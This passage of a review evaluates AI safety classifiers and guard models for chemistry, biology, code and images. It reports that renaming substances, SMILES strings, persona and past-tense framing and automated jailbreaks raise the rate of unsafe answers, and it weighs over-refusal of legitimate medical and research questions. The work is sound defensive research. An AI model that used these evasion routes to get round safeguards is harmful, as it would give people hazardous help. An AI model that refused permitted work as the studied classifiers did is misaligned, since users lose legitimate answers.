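- **Synthesis:** a request to explain how to make it. About a quarter of these substances were harmless, and the assistant was supposed to help with those.

The researchers then repeated the prompts with a different name for each substance. According to the main text, they replaced common names with less familiar scientific ones, but according to the appendix, they collected widely used synonyms. For the synthesis task, they also tried an automated jailbreak method and an instruction to reason step by step. GPT-4o listed every chemical in each answer, then rated the answer's safety using the chemicals' official hazard classes from a database.

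Changing the name increased the share of unsafe answers more than the automated jailbreak did. But the altered requests also tended to produce worse answers. On the yes-or-no tasks, the models, including GPT-4o, did little better than guessing. An assistant that doesn't recognize a substance may fail to refuse and then give useless chemistry, so the safety ratings probably overstate the danger. Han and colleagues partly blame tokenizers, which split the names into pieces of four to six characters. Pieces of that length are about normal for English text, so their other explanation, that such names are rare in training data, seems more likely.

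The ten models, which include GPT-3.5 and Llama 2, are long out of date. The benchmark and most of the later chemistry studies test only assistants, with no separate classifier.

### The same compounds as names and as strings

In *The Dual-use Dilemma in LLMs*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) ran a paired test with 633 illegal or controlled compounds and 633 lawful ones. They looked up a SMILES string for each compound in PubChem, a public chemical database, then asked assistants how to make it, using five phrasings. Their dataset, LibraChemQA, has one version with compound names and one with SMILES strings. In the table, "answered" is the percentage of unlawful requests that got through, and "blocked" is the percentage of lawful requests that did not.

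| Model | Unlawful answered, names | Unlawful answered, strings | Lawful blocked, names | Lawful blocked, strings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 | 1.5 | 19.6 | 65.6 | 72.5 |
| GPT-4o | 21.7 | 87.1 | 32.9 | 31.3 |
| Llama 3 | 24.9 | 89.6 | 29.6 | 29.8 |
| Llama 2 | 5.4 | 20.0 | 51.4 | 79.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 93.7 | 100.0 | 0.1 | 3.8 |
| LibraChem (Llama 2 with extra training) | 3.9 | 8.6 | 36.3 | 65.6 |

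GPT-4o answered about a fifth of the unlawful requests when they named the compound and about seven eighths when they gave it as a string in chemical notation. With strings, it blocked 12.9% of the unlawful requests but 31.3% of the lawful ones, so its remaining blocks didn't come from recognizing dangerous compounds. Llama 3 showed the same pattern. Claude 3 and Llama 2 blocked most of the unlawful requests with strings, but they also blocked most of the lawful ones.

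The scoring is crude. An answer counts as blocked if it contains a word such as "toxic" or "hazardous", so a correct, lawful answer with a safety warning can count as a refusal. An answer counts as passed if it describes any synthesis, even if the chemistry is wrong. The rates for strings therefore show that caution disappeared, but not that users got working instructions.

The researchers tried to fix this by training Llama 2 on triplets of a request, a preferred answer and a rejected one. For an illegal compound, the preferred answer is a refusal. The resulting model, LibraChem, answered fewer unlawful requests and blocked fewer lawful ones than Llama 2 in both notations. But it still answered only 63.7% of lawful requests with names and 34.4% with SMILES strings, about half the rate of GPT-4o or Llama 3.

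These results also look better than they should, because the test reuses the training compounds in reworded requests. A model could do well by memorizing which strings to refuse, and Zhang and colleagues did not test it on new compounds. They used the two versions of the data separately, so the experiment doesn't show whether training on names and strings together would teach a model that they refer to the same compounds.

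More recent evidence on strings is limited. Makri and colleagues noticed that Claude Opus 4.6 refused to say whether one hazardous compound has a smell when they gave its name, but answered correctly when they gave its SMILES string. For another compound, it refused both forms. Claude Opus 4.5 did not refuse in either case. They attribute the refusals to a safety filter, but an outside observer can't tell whether a separate classifier blocked the question or the assistant itself refused. The difference between name and string also appeared for only one compound, and the question was a legitimate one about toxicology.

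### Molecular graphs

Some specialized chemistry models accept a molecular graph, a data structure that lists atoms and the bonds between them, alongside the user's text. A text classifier can't read the graph. *SafeMol* (Wang, Wang et al., 2026) compared requests with and without a graph on two such models. Omni-Mol v2 produced usable hazardous procedures for 38% of harmful requests from text alone and 66% with the graph. ReactXT's rate fell from 27% to zero with the graph, but its performance on ordinary tasks also collapsed, so it had probably just stopped working.

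The researchers then trained the models on harmful requests, permitted questions about hazardous molecules, and ordinary chemistry tasks, while also pushing each model's internal representations of graphs and text closer together. After training, harmful requests in both forms never succeeded against Omni-Mol, and it refused only 1% of the permitted questions about hazardous molecules. It also refused 15.6% of ordinary tasks from text alone and 10.7% with the graph, up from none before. ReactXT refused more than a third of its ordinary tasks. Wang and colleagues call the balance favourable, which seems fair for the permitted questions about hazardous molecules but too favourable for the ordinary tasks.

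### Scientific agents built on the same models

Many chemists will use a language model through an agent, which surrounds the model with instructions, memory and scientific software. *Do AI-for-Science Agents Preserve Model Safety?* (Lee, Sriram and Erichson, October 2026) compared five such agents with the four GPT models they ran on, using 50 requests for ways to make a compound more harmful. Both example requests printed in the paper ask for the answer in SMILES.

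The researchers tested each request in four conditions: asked directly, framed with a scientific persona, reworded in the past tense, and revised after each reply by an automated attack. In the first three, they sampled three answers per request and counted a success if any was harmful. They ran the automated attack once per request and judged its three best attempts. The table gives each base model's attack success rate in percent and, below it, the change in percentage points when the model runs inside an agent.

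| | Direct, GPT-5.2 | Direct, GPT-5.5 | Direct, GPT-5.6 Luna | Direct, GPT-6 Luna | Automated, GPT-5.2 | Automated, GPT-5.5 | Automated, GPT-5.6 Luna | Automated, GPT-6 Luna |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 2 | 4 | 10 | 4 | 56 | 2 | 10 | 2 |
| CACTUS | +2 | +4 | +4 | −2 | −20 | +58 | +56 | +22 |
| ChemToolAgent | +18 | +4 | 0 | 0 | +20 | +58 | +32 | +24 |
| Biomni | +22 | +10 | −2 | 0 | +20 | +54 | +40 | +26 |
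| STELLA | 0 | 0 | −2 | −2 | +6 | +52 | +40 | +28 |
| DrugAgent | +70 | +46 | +18 | 0 | +2 | +36 | +18 | +6 |

Each of the 50 requests is worth two percentage points, so the small differences mean nothing, but the large ones are hard to dismiss. GPT-5.5 by itself resisted the automated attack on 49 requests, but on only 20 inside CACTUS or ChemToolAgent. The changes ranged from −4 to +52 points when requests used the persona and from −16 to +42 when they were in the past tense. When asked directly, the newest model, GPT-6 Luna, was no worse inside any agent, but all five agents made it more vulnerable to the automated attack.

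We don't know why, but disabling the tools or memory in two of the agents made little difference, which suggests that the agents' instructions or the way they divide up a task may matter more. We also don't know how dangerous the answers were, because GPT-5.5 judged them all and no chemist checked them. DrugAgent's 70-point rise came with a fall from 62% to 28% on a test of difficult science questions, so some of its harmful answers were probably wrong.

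Lee and colleagues did not test a separate safety classifier. The model's refusals changed when an agent was used, but an input classifier would receive the same text for a direct request either way, so its output would not change. That is a good reason for operators to have one. The classifier would still need to interpret the chemistry correctly, and one that screens only the chat would miss anything the agent exchanges with its tools.

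### Source code and mathematical notation

Guard models have at least been tested on code. *Poly-Guard* (Kang, Chen and colleagues, 2025; unrelated to Kumar and colleagues' PolyGuard) tested 19 of them on more than 100,000 items in eight domains. One domain covers insecure or biased code, and another covers cybersecurity threats such as malware and phishing. The table gives miss rates in percent for nine of the models.

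| System | Insecure or biased code | Cybersecurity threats |
|---|---|---|
| Aegis Defensive (NVIDIA) | 43.9 | 19.2 |
| Granite Guardian 3B (IBM) | 45.4 | 10.0 |
| WildGuard | 49.7 | 13.8 |
| AWS Bedrock Guardrails | 62.6 | 20.3 |
| GPT-4o used as a guard | 66.9 | 9.8 |
| Llama Guard 4 | 71.0 | 24.1 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 92.5 | 30.2 |
| OpenAI's newer moderation API | 99.9 | 53.1 |
| Azure AI Content Safety | 99.9 | 98.2 |

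Even the best of the 19 classifiers, Aegis Defensive, missed 44% of the unsafe items about code. Its F1 score implies that it also flagged roughly a fifth of the harmless counterparts the researchers generated, if there are about as many harmless items as harmful ones.

Most of these classifiers were built to catch hate, violence or crime, so their policies may not cover a request for code with a security flaw, much as Llama Guard 3's didn't cover insults. This likely explains many of the misses, and the lower miss rates on cybersecurity threats fit that explanation. The benchmark's items are statements, instructions and conversations, with no matched versions in plain English and in code. The results therefore show that the classifiers cover this subject badly, but not how much of the problem comes from the notation.

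A specialized scanner may do better on the narrower task of finding security flaws in finished code. *LlamaFirewall* (2025) describes CodeShield, which applies fixed rules to code in seven programming languages. On hand-labelled samples written by language models, CodeShield missed 21% of the insecure code, and 96% of its flags were correct. Because it looks for known patterns of weakness, it could miss malicious code that contains no programming error.

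There is little else to compare these results with. *Scam2Prompt* (2025), which examines malicious code that models write in response to ordinary developer requests, describes an NVIDIA guard set-up as the only appropriate open-source baseline for its purpose. There seems to be no comparable benchmark of guard models for mathematical notation, so any miss rate given for it would be a guess.

### Converting notation before filtering

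The most direct remedy for chemistry is normalization, which means converting every way of writing a substance into one standard form before the classifier runs. The system would:

1. find the chemical names and structural strings in a message;
2. look each one up in a database and retrieve a standard identifier, common name and hazard class;
3. add this information to the message;
4. pass the expanded message to the classifier.

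Databases already do much of this normalization. *ChEmREF* (2025), a benchmark for chemical emergency response, uses the single standard SMILES string that PubChem provides for each compound. In a small trial by Han and colleagues, GPT-4o answered questions about chemical hazards more accurately when it could search Google and Wikipedia, but more often failed to finish. None of these studies compares a classifier's miss rate with and without normalization, so the benefit is plausible but unmeasured.

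Normalization has limits. A database can't supply the common name of a new compound, and a request may describe a family of molecules or only part of a molecule. Blocking every message that mentions a listed substance would also stop pharmacists, students and emergency workers from asking legitimate questions. The classifier should therefore use the database to inform its decision, but it still has to judge what the user wants to do.

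Operators can also check the output. If the assistant answers a string in ordinary sentences, the classifier can work with familiar words, but if the reply is also a string, as in the requests that Lee and colleagues used, the system has to normalize the reply too. Such a check could follow the scoring method in ChemSafetyBench, which looks up every substance in an answer before rating it, though the lookups add delay.

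A safety check has to cover everything the user can read, including the model's visible reasoning. Zhang and colleagues found that DeepSeek-R1 sometimes revealed dangerous details in its reasoning even when its final answer included a warning. DeepSeek's website blocked some sensitive outputs at the last stage, but its API did not, and anyone who runs the open model on their own computer can leave the filter out.

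A classifier could also be built on a language model already trained on the subject. *A Blind Spot in Alignment* (2026) trains a small input classifier on top of a model trained on biomedical papers, although hazards in biological data files raise separate problems. A chemistry equivalent would use a model trained on both chemical names and structural strings, and would be tested on compounds that were not in the training data.

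## Separating hazardous from ordinary biology

People mostly ask about biology in ordinary words, which safety classifiers can process more easily than chemical notation. But a medical student, a vaccine researcher and someone planning an attack may all ask about the same virus. The best-documented weakness of classifiers in biology is a high false-alarm rate, though they also miss hazards in data files.

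### Claude Fable 5 on medical questions

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 with new classifiers for biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. In *Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems*, Okonkwo, Hodgson and colleagues (2026) tested the model in July on 6,845 questions from eight public test sets, counting refusals separately from wrong answers.

| Test set | Content | Questions | Refused | Share refused |
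|---|---|---|---|---|
| RareBench | Diagnosing rare diseases from symptoms | 1,122 | 1,115 | 99.4% |
| PathVQA | Images of tissue | 171 | 71 | 41.5% |
| PubMedQA | Questions about research abstracts | 1,000 | 200 | 20.0% |
| MedQA | US medical licensing exam | 1,273 | 222 | 17.4% |
| MedXpertQA, text | Specialist exams | 2,450 | 305 | 12.4% |
| MedXpertQA, images | Specialist exams with clinical images | 400 | 32 | 8.0% |
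| VQA-RAD and SLAKE | Radiology images | 429 | 0 | 0% |

The zero in the last row is inferred from the study's total of 1,945 refusals, all of which came from the other six sets. GPT-5 and two older Claude models refused at most 0.4% of the questions in any text set.

The refused exam questions were not especially hard. Fable 5 refused or wrongly answered 258 MedQA questions, and the other three models all got 215 of these right. About 92% of the MedQA questions it refused were from Step 1, which covers basic science such as physiology and pharmacology, compared with only 45% of the questions it answered. These shares imply that it refused about 30% of Step 1 questions but only 3% of the later, more clinical ones.

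For RareBench, the researchers' standard prompt described the model as a decision-support system assisting a specialist physician. When they repeated the 1,115 refused cases with a plainer prompt about "a patient", Fable 5 answered 104. It still refused 622 of 624 cases from one collection, made up almost entirely of severe childhood metabolic disorders such as phenylketonuria. In another collection it refused only 40 of 82, and the cases it answered were mostly autoimmune diseases in adults. (The paper assigns these rates to the original prompt, but they add up exactly to the results of the second run. Under the original prompt, the model refused nearly every case, whatever the disease.)

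The pattern has exceptions. The model answered two cases of Marfan syndrome from the same collection but refused a third. Okonkwo and colleagues ran each prompt only once per question, so some of these differences may be due to chance.

The researchers offer two explanations for the refusals. If Anthropic's documented biology classifier caused them, it was blocking material far outside its stated scope, and far more often than the 5% of sessions Anthropic gives as an upper limit. If something else caused them, Fable 5 had a safeguard that Anthropic had not described. The researchers could not tell which was true because they had access only to the model's outputs.

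### Anthropic's stated scope and the August update

The classifier is the much more likely cause, but the claim about its scope seems wrong. Okonkwo and colleagues inferred the scope from the launch announcement's example of predicting how genetic changes affect a virus's outer shell. However, Anthropic wrote in the same announcement that Fable 5 would, for now, send "most requests related to biology and chemistry" to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. The 5% figure is an average over all sessions, most of which presumably don't involve biology. If one session in 30 involved biology and all of those biology sessions triggered the classifier, the overall rate would be 3.3%.

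The form of the refusals also suggests that they came from a classifier. Every RareBench refusal was a refusal code with no text, as one would expect if a separate system had blocked the request before the assistant wrote anything. Okonkwo and colleagues found no sign that Opus 4.8 ever took over, which they count as evidence against the documented mechanism. But *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, a DeepLearning.AI article about evaluators who had the same difficulty, reports that some flagged prompts went to a weaker model and others were refused outright.

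This doesn't explain why four fifths of the PubMedQA questions got through. The classifier may have treated clinical care as separate from biology, which would fit the exam results but not the metabolic cases.

Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (August 7, 2026) confirms that the company deliberately launched the model with "almost all biology queries blocked". It also announces an update that cut biology-related fallbacks (handovers to a weaker model) by about 85% in the company's tests. The team rewrote the rules for what the classifier should flag, described harmless uses in more detail, and retrained the classifier. If the new version catches as much harm as the old one, about six in seven of the earlier biology flags were unnecessary by Anthropic's own standard. Anthropic reports that the classifier still generally triggers on harmful and dual-use content, but gives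 no miss rate.

Questions about everyday health, coursework and clinical care should now mostly get through. Questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to a weaker model, now Claude Opus 5. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* reports that biology questions put directly to Opus 5 do not trigger a fallback, because Anthropic considers that model less dangerous in biology. Okonkwo and colleagues' refusal rates are for Fable 5 before the update.

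### BioTIER's three risk sets

A narrower filter needs a definition of hazardous biology. In *BioTIER*, Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues (2026) at the biosecurity organization SecureBio propose one that divides biology into three sets.

- **Catastrophe Avoidance** (249 prompts): a small number of extremely risky topics, such as obtaining dangerous live pathogens or getting around the checks on DNA orders. Assistants should refuse these requests from general users.
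- **Biomedical DURC** (149 prompts): "dual-use research of concern", such as detailed methods for engineering viruses in general. Assistants should refuse the public but may answer verified researchers.
- **Related Biology** (144 prompts): harmless biology, including general or widely known facts about risky subjects. Assistants should always answer.

Fifteen specialists wrote the prompts, and the team ran each one ten times on 52 models. A reply counted as an answer if it supplied what the user asked for, even if it was wrong. The table combines the first two sets as "risky" and gives percentages from the first round of tests. Where the paper reports only a range for a group of models, the table gives that range.

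| Model | Risky prompts refused | Harmless prompts answered |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 96.4 | 76.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 95.5 | 78.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 94.9 | 86–89 |
| Grok 4.20 | 80.2 | 95–98 |
| o3-pro | 76.1 | 95–98 |
| GPT-5.5 | 67.2 | 98–100 |
| gpt-oss 120B | 47.1 | 98–100 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 45.5 | 98–100 |

The strictest Claude models refused nearly all the risky prompts but also up to a quarter of the harmless ones. For Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7, the refusals of harmless prompts clustered in subjects close to the boundary, such as virology and biosafety, so they are weak evidence of how the models treat ordinary biology. Claude models were more likely than others to refuse conceptual questions as well as practical ones. Models from OpenAI and xAI mostly fell in the middle. Of the open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, none refused more of the risky prompts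 than gpt-oss 120B.

Even the four strictest models were weak on one topic, which Marshall and colleagues keep secret. It accounted for 42 to 45% of the risky prompts those models answered, and most of the 52 models answered every prompt on it.

A July 2 retest of Gemini 3.1 Pro is good evidence that a well-aimed filter can block more risky prompts with little effect on harmless ones. The model refused 73.5% of the risky prompts, up from 45.5%, while its score on the harmless prompts changed by no more than about two points. Google's API-level filter accounted for none of its refusals in the first round and nearly all of them in the second. Over the same period, GPT-5.5's refusal rate fell by 15 points and Grok 4.20's by 12, so rankings of this kind soon go out of date.

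The combined score hides a distinction that the three sets were meant to make. A model that refused every Catastrophe Avoidance prompt and answered every Biomedical DURC prompt would score 63%, and those responses would be correct for a verified researcher. GPT-5.5's 67% could reflect similarly selective refusals or just inconsistent ones.

### Alarming words and hazards in data files

BioTIER asks its questions in plain text, but a working biologist often gives an AI agent a file to analyse. Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues (2026), in *BioSecBench-Refusal*, wrote two sets of such tasks:

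- **Routine** (61 tasks): legitimate analyses adapted from published research, often containing words such as "toxin" or "pathogen". One task asks for small proteins that bind to a cobra toxin, as in antivenom research.
- **Red-Team** (46 tasks): fictional requests in neutral language, with a hazard that becomes clear only from the attached data. One asks for help producing a protein identified only by a sequence file, and the protein is toxic.

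Across 16 combinations of a model and the software that runs it as an agent, refusal rates ranged from 7 to 74% on the Routine tasks and from 1 to 62% on the Red-Team tasks. Nearly every combination refused the Routine tasks, which are legitimate work, more often than the Red-Team tasks. Most refusals came from the provider's filter before the agent had examined anything. OpenAI's filter blocked 40% of GPT-5.5's Routine tasks, and the model itself refused another 4%.

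Wintermute and colleagues conclude that refusals follow the surface wording of a request, so a flagged keyword triggers a refusal while a hazard in a protein file passes unnoticed. They cite a correlation of 0.91 between the two refusal rates across the 16 combinations, but that would also arise if some providers were stricter about everything. The researchers also chose alarming language for one set and avoided it in the other. Their test shows convincingly that filters can fail when harmless requests sound alarming or hazardous ones sound harmless, but not how often that happens in real research. Testing the same tasks in both alarming and neutral wording would isolate the effect of wording.

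Asking the agent to reason about the risk helped only a little. When the researchers asked GPT-5.5 and Grok to judge whether each task was acceptable, the models correctly refused 14.5 to 19.6% of the Red-Team tasks, compared with 13% when they received only the task. But GPT-5.5 also rejected 20% of the Routine tasks on its own judgement, up from 4%, so asking about risk seems to have made it more likely to refuse tasks in general.

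### Which filter blocked the request

A company that builds a biology assistant on someone else's model may add its own filter to the provider's. Mahato (2026), in *Safeguard-Conditioned Uplift*, separates the effects of the two with a simple equation for each request:

blocked = P + (1 − P) × D

A company can run its own filter on the requests that an AI provider lets through. This filter can only add blocks, so it can't undo the provider's false alarms. On one set of legitimate biology questions, providers blocked 33.1% of those sent to Claude Opus 4.8 and 32.0% of those sent to Sonnet 4.6, but none of those sent to Gemini 3.5 or OpenAI's o4-mini. Mahato had set a limit of 20% for interference with legitimate questions, so no added filter could have brought the two Claude models within it.

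He then tested Claude Opus 4.5 on 47 matched pairs of dual-use and harmless prompts. Anthropic's safeguards blocked all 47 dual-use prompts and 21 of the harmless ones, a difference of 55.3 percentage points. A keyword-based filter blocked no additional prompts. A second filter, which used a Gemini model, blocked two more harmless prompts, but only because it returned malformed verdicts that the study counted as blocks. Someone who looked only at the final results would have credited both filters with blocks made by Anthropic's safeguards.

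On 104 new pairs of risky and harmless prompts, Anthropic's safeguards blocked 92 of the risky prompts and 31 of the harmless ones. The keyword filter caught three more risky prompts without adding false alarms, while the Gemini filter added 11 false alarms and caught no more risky prompts. Both set-ups exceeded the 20% limit on blocked harmless prompts, but the system with the keyword filter blocked none of the questions in a held-out test of ordinary research tasks. A false-alarm rate in biology is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how closely the harmless questions resemble dangerous ones.

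### Screening gene-editing plans

Some checks examine the biological design itself instead of the user's words. Ali, Delhibabu and Nelson (2026), in *BioFirewall*, describe a set of rules that screens plans for editing a human genome before anyone carries them out. It refused none of 288 legitimate plans, but the result is weaker than it sounds. If a system raises no false alarms in n independent trials, the 95% upper limit on its true false-alarm rate is:

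upper limit = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

The limit is 1.03% if all 288 plans are treated as independent, but Ali and colleagues generated them from three templates, and 280 differ only in the name of the gene. If each template counts as one sample (n = 3), the limit is 63.2%. They report both figures and claim no guarantee for real use. The count of zero includes only outright refusals, not plans that the system would send for human review.

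Another classifier, which reads protein sequences and isn't part of the released system, caught 72% of toxins in testing and wrongly flagged 4 of 362 harmless proteins (1.1%). The 95% interval for the share of toxins caught is wide, from 43% to 89%. The test used safer toxins as stand-ins for the proteins that most worry biosecurity experts, and those proteins may be easier or harder to recognize.

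General language models did worse on the same sequences. Claude Haiku 4.5 judged all 482 toxins acceptable. Opus 4.8 declined to assess 368 of the 482 toxins but only 24 of the 362 harmless proteins. If those refusals count as flags, Opus caught 83% of the toxins with a false-alarm rate of 8.0%. The specialized classifier caught 98.8% at the same false-alarm rate. The instructions were the same for every protein, so Opus's refusals cannot have depended on wording alone. This is some evidence that current safeguards don't react only to keywords, though the study doesn't establish whether the assistant or a separate filter recognized the toxins.

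### Why most flags are false

Even an accurate classifier will mostly flag innocent people if dangerous requests are rare. In this invented example, one request in 100,000 is hazardous. The classifier catches 95% of hazardous requests and wrongly flags 0.5% of harmless ones. Out of 10 million requests:

| | Requests | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Hazardous | 100 | 95 |
| Harmless | 9,999,900 | about 50,000 |

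Only 95 of about 50,095 flags are correct, a precision of 0.2%. In general, if p is the share of requests that are hazardous, r the recall and f the false-alarm rate, then:

precision = p × r / (p × r + (1 − p) × f)

Raising recall to 100% would barely change the share of flags that are correct. Cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.05% would raise that share to 1.9%. For half the flags to be correct, the classifier could wrongly flag only about one in 100,000 harmless requests. By the formula for the upper limit, confirming a rate that low would take about 300,000 independent harmless requests with no false alarms, far more than any of these biology studies used.

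A single flag is therefore very weak evidence that someone means harm and would be a poor reason to close an account. Blocking the request may still be sensible. In the example, the classifier inconveniences about 526 people for each hazardous request it stops. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much harm the request could have done and what those people lose.

### Broad blocking or vetted access

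Anthropic argues for broad blocking because intent is hard to judge. Producing a live vaccine requires growing the pathogen it protects against, and the blood-pressure drug captopril came from research on snake venom. A skilled attacker can disguise dangerous work as ordinary research. *Anthropic says it blocked researchers using Claude for possible bioweapon research*, in Tom's Guide, points out that an attacker can also divide the work into tasks that each look innocent. Anthropic also judges that Fable 5 could give such an attacker help they couldn't find elsewhere. Unlike a narrow filter, a very broad one doesn't have to recognize each dangerous step, only that the subject is biology. Anthropic says the alternative was to delay the model for everyone by weeks or months.

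Some real cases support this concern. Leong (2026), in *Anthropic Threat Report Exposes Attempts To Build Biological Weapons With Claude*, summarizes five that Anthropic disclosed in September. In one, a user affiliated with a military research institute asked for help with a grant application to make the chikungunya virus more transmissible. Anthropic could not determine whether the researchers it blocked had harmful aims, and the public account of these cases is its own. Its classifiers flagged the grant application in May, before the release of Fable 5 and its broader filter, so the case supports having a biology classifier more than it supports blocking nearly all of biology.

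Researchers object that broad blocking is certain to harm legitimate work, while the protection it offers is uncertain. A doctor with a rare metabolic case, for example, might benefit from a stronger model. Wintermute and colleagues add that one refusal partway through an agent's work can make the whole task fail. People with bad intentions can also turn to less restrictive models. The least restrictive model in BioTIER answered 95% of the risky prompts, although nobody checked whether its answers were accurate. Marshall and colleagues also cite a randomized trial in which mid-2025 models gave novices no statistically significant overall advantage in virology-related laboratory work. This is only mildly reassuring, because many participants in both groups failed to complete the work, newer models are more capable, and Anthropic worries about well-resourced groups as well as novices.

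How much a false alarm harms the user depends heavily on what happens to the blocked question. On MedQA, Opus 4.8 scored 95.0%, and Fable 5 scored 96.6% on the questions it answered, so a student whose question went to Opus would have lost very little. Okonkwo and colleagues, who used the API, got no answer to their blocked questions. Broad blocking seems defensible as a temporary measure when another good model takes over, but much less so when the request fails. Anthropic's August update also suggests that much of the blocking was avoidable, since the company removed most of it within two months.

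The main proposed compromise is vetted access, which would give verified researchers a looser filter and remove many false alarms without loosening the filter for everyone else. Anthropic now runs a Life Sciences Verification Program that offers professionals several Claude models with more permissive biology safeguards. IntuitionLabs describes the programme as invite-only and reports that the newer Fable 5.1 still sends dual-use questions to Opus 5. Similarly, when BioFirewall flags a plan but does not refuse it, a verified user can proceed after a review, while an unverified user has to wait. Ali and colleagues leave credential checks to whoever runs the system.

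That check is difficult because students, small laboratories and independent researchers may have trouble proving that they qualify. Credentials also don't show what someone's work is for, and some of the people Anthropic blocked were scientists who might well have passed an identity check. Marshall and colleagues would therefore keep the Catastrophe Avoidance topics closed even to most verified biologists, and BioFirewall doesn't let any user, however well verified, unlock a plan it has refused.

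## Images and combinations of picture and text

Like the data files in the biology tests, a picture can contain a hazard that the user's message doesn't mention. The hazard may be what the picture shows, such as a violent scene, or text inside it, as on a poster or screenshot. In other cases, the picture and message may be harmful only in combination. *OMNIGUARD* (Zhu, Wen and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who writes "I want to fly" and attaches a photo of a person standing on a rooftop. The message and photo are each harmless alone, but together they suggest a risk of suicide.

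What a filter can detect depends on what it receives.

| Where the harm lies | Text filter | Image classifier | Combined guard |
|---|---|---|---|
| In what the picture shows | Cannot detect it | Can, if its training covered that kind of scene | Can, on the same condition |
| In words inside the picture | Only if other software transcribes them first | Only if it can read | Only if it can read |
| Only in picture and message together | Cannot detect it | Cannot, because it never receives the message | Can, if it connects the two |

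Memes are a partial exception. The caption is part of the picture, so an image classifier receives both halves of the joke.

### Pictures on their own

*SingGuard* (Bai, He and colleagues, 2026) compared 15 models on six sets of images with no accompanying message. The researchers work at Ant Group, a Chinese financial technology company, and three of the models are versions of their own guard, also called SingGuard. The table gives F1 scores for six models. UnsafeBench covers many kinds of harm in real and AI-generated images.

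| System | UnsafeBench | Pornography | Hateful memes | Weapons | Crime scenes | Violence | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 Vision | 0.43 | 0.83 | 0.65 | 0.0025 | 0.72 | 0.19 | 0.47 |
| Llama Guard 4 | 0.49 | 0.85 | 0.67 | 0.66 | 0.62 | 0.67 | 0.66 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.74 | 0.90 | 0.78 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.54 | 0.86 | 0.88 | 0.87 | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.81 |
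| GuardReasoner-VL | 0.84 | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.85 | 0.86 |
| SingGuard 4B | 0.80 | 0.92 | 0.85 | 0.98 | 0.94 | 1.00 | 0.91 |

Llama Guard 3 Vision, Meta's guard for conversations about images, detected almost no weapons, with an F1 of 0.0025. Even if the test set had ten harmless images for every image of a weapon, that score would mean the model caught at most 1.4% of the weapons. It scored 0.83 on pornography, so it can process images.

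Part of the reason is probably that Meta designed the model only for conversations, as Zhu, Wen and colleagues point out. They also tested it on images without a conversation, and it marked every image in three test sets as safe. One of those sets was UnsafeBench, on which it scored 0.43 in Bai and colleagues' comparison, so the result depends a good deal on how the tester presents the image. Policy probably matters too, because some of the weapon pictures come from data made for training object detectors, and few chat assistants have rules against a photo of a gun. The score is good evidence that an operator shouldn't use this guard to screen uploaded photos, but weak evidence about how it handles a question about a photo.

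The newer Llama Guard 4 no longer fails completely on any of the six sets, but its average of 0.66 is still well below most other models' averages.

In Bai and colleagues' table, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro score slightly above 0.87 on hateful memes, although the paper says no model does. The paper also calls memes the hardest test for every model, but they are GPT-5.1's best result of the six tests. UnsafeBench is harder on average, with a mean score of 0.61 across all 15 models, compared with 0.80 for memes. Even so, the best meme scores are low compared with the perfect scores that several models reach on violence. To recognize a hateful meme, a model has to read the caption, interpret the picture and know which group the meme attacks. If half the memes are hateful, a model that flagged all of them would score 0.67, which is about what both Llama Guards scored.

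SingGuard leads partly because its developers trained it on images from the same families of datasets as the tests, though they kept the official test images out of training. They also built a benchmark, SingGuard-Bench, whose harmless images include many that merely look risky, such as medical or artistic ones. The error rates below, in percent, are calculated from the precision and recall given in the paper. "Ordinary" combinations pair a picture with a message, with no special effort to hide the harm. Disguised ones include pairs in which the picture and the message each look harmless on their own.

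| System | Unsafe images missed | Harmless images flagged | Ordinary unsafe combinations missed | Disguised unsafe combinations missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SingGuard 8B | 4 | 15 | 0.4 | 8 |
| LLaVAShield | 1 | 68 | 0.3 | 2 |
| GuardReasoner-VL 7B | 28 | 12 | 8 | 63 |
| Llama Guard 4 | 47 | 8 | 33 | 32 |
| Qwen3-VL 8B (a general model) | 50 | 3 | 3 | 73 |

LLaVAShield has the lowest miss rates, but it flags two thirds of the harmless images. GuardReasoner-VL, the strongest rival on single images, misses 8% of the ordinary combinations and 63% of the disguised ones. SingGuard does much better on disguised combinations, but its developers generated part of its training data with the same method used to build the test, which splits a harmful request between picture and text. The four image scores for SingGuard's 4B version on this benchmark are identical to its scores on a multilingual text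 test, which looks like a copying error.

VLSBench, a public test, gives similar evidence without that advantage for SingGuard's rivals or for SingGuard's own recipe. It pairs unsafe pictures with harmless-looking messages. Llama Guard 4 received both the picture and the text, but its F1 score was 0.12. Because every item is unsafe, that score means it caught only about 6% of them.

### A guard that takes its image policy from the prompt

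*SAFEVISION* (Xu, Pan and colleagues, 2025) describes an image-only guard that takes its policy as written text, as gpt-oss-safeguard does. The guard can return a label alone or a label with an explanation.

To build the training data, the researchers took pictures from LAION-400M, a huge collection from the web, and used a small classifier to pick out likely harmful ones. Four vision-language models, which accept both images and text, then checked each picture against the definition of its category, and the researchers kept it only if all four agreed that it fit. They also wrote six question-and-answer pairs per image, because training on a single repeated question had made models worse at understanding pictures and following policies.

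SafeVision reached 92.0% accuracy on this data, 8.6 percentage points higher than GPT-4o. That test is probably too easy, because the unanimous vote removed the images that models disagreed about. The researchers' second test set is better because people labelled its 2,863 images by hand. SafeVision scored 91.3% on it, 15.5 points higher than GPT-4o. But more than three quarters of those images are AI-generated, and the categories include alcohol and identity cards, which many assistants would allow. Accuracy also combines misses and false alarms, so an operator can't tell from these two figures which error is more common. Like any image-only filter, SafeVision can't detect harm that depends on the user's message.

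### Training one guard for four media

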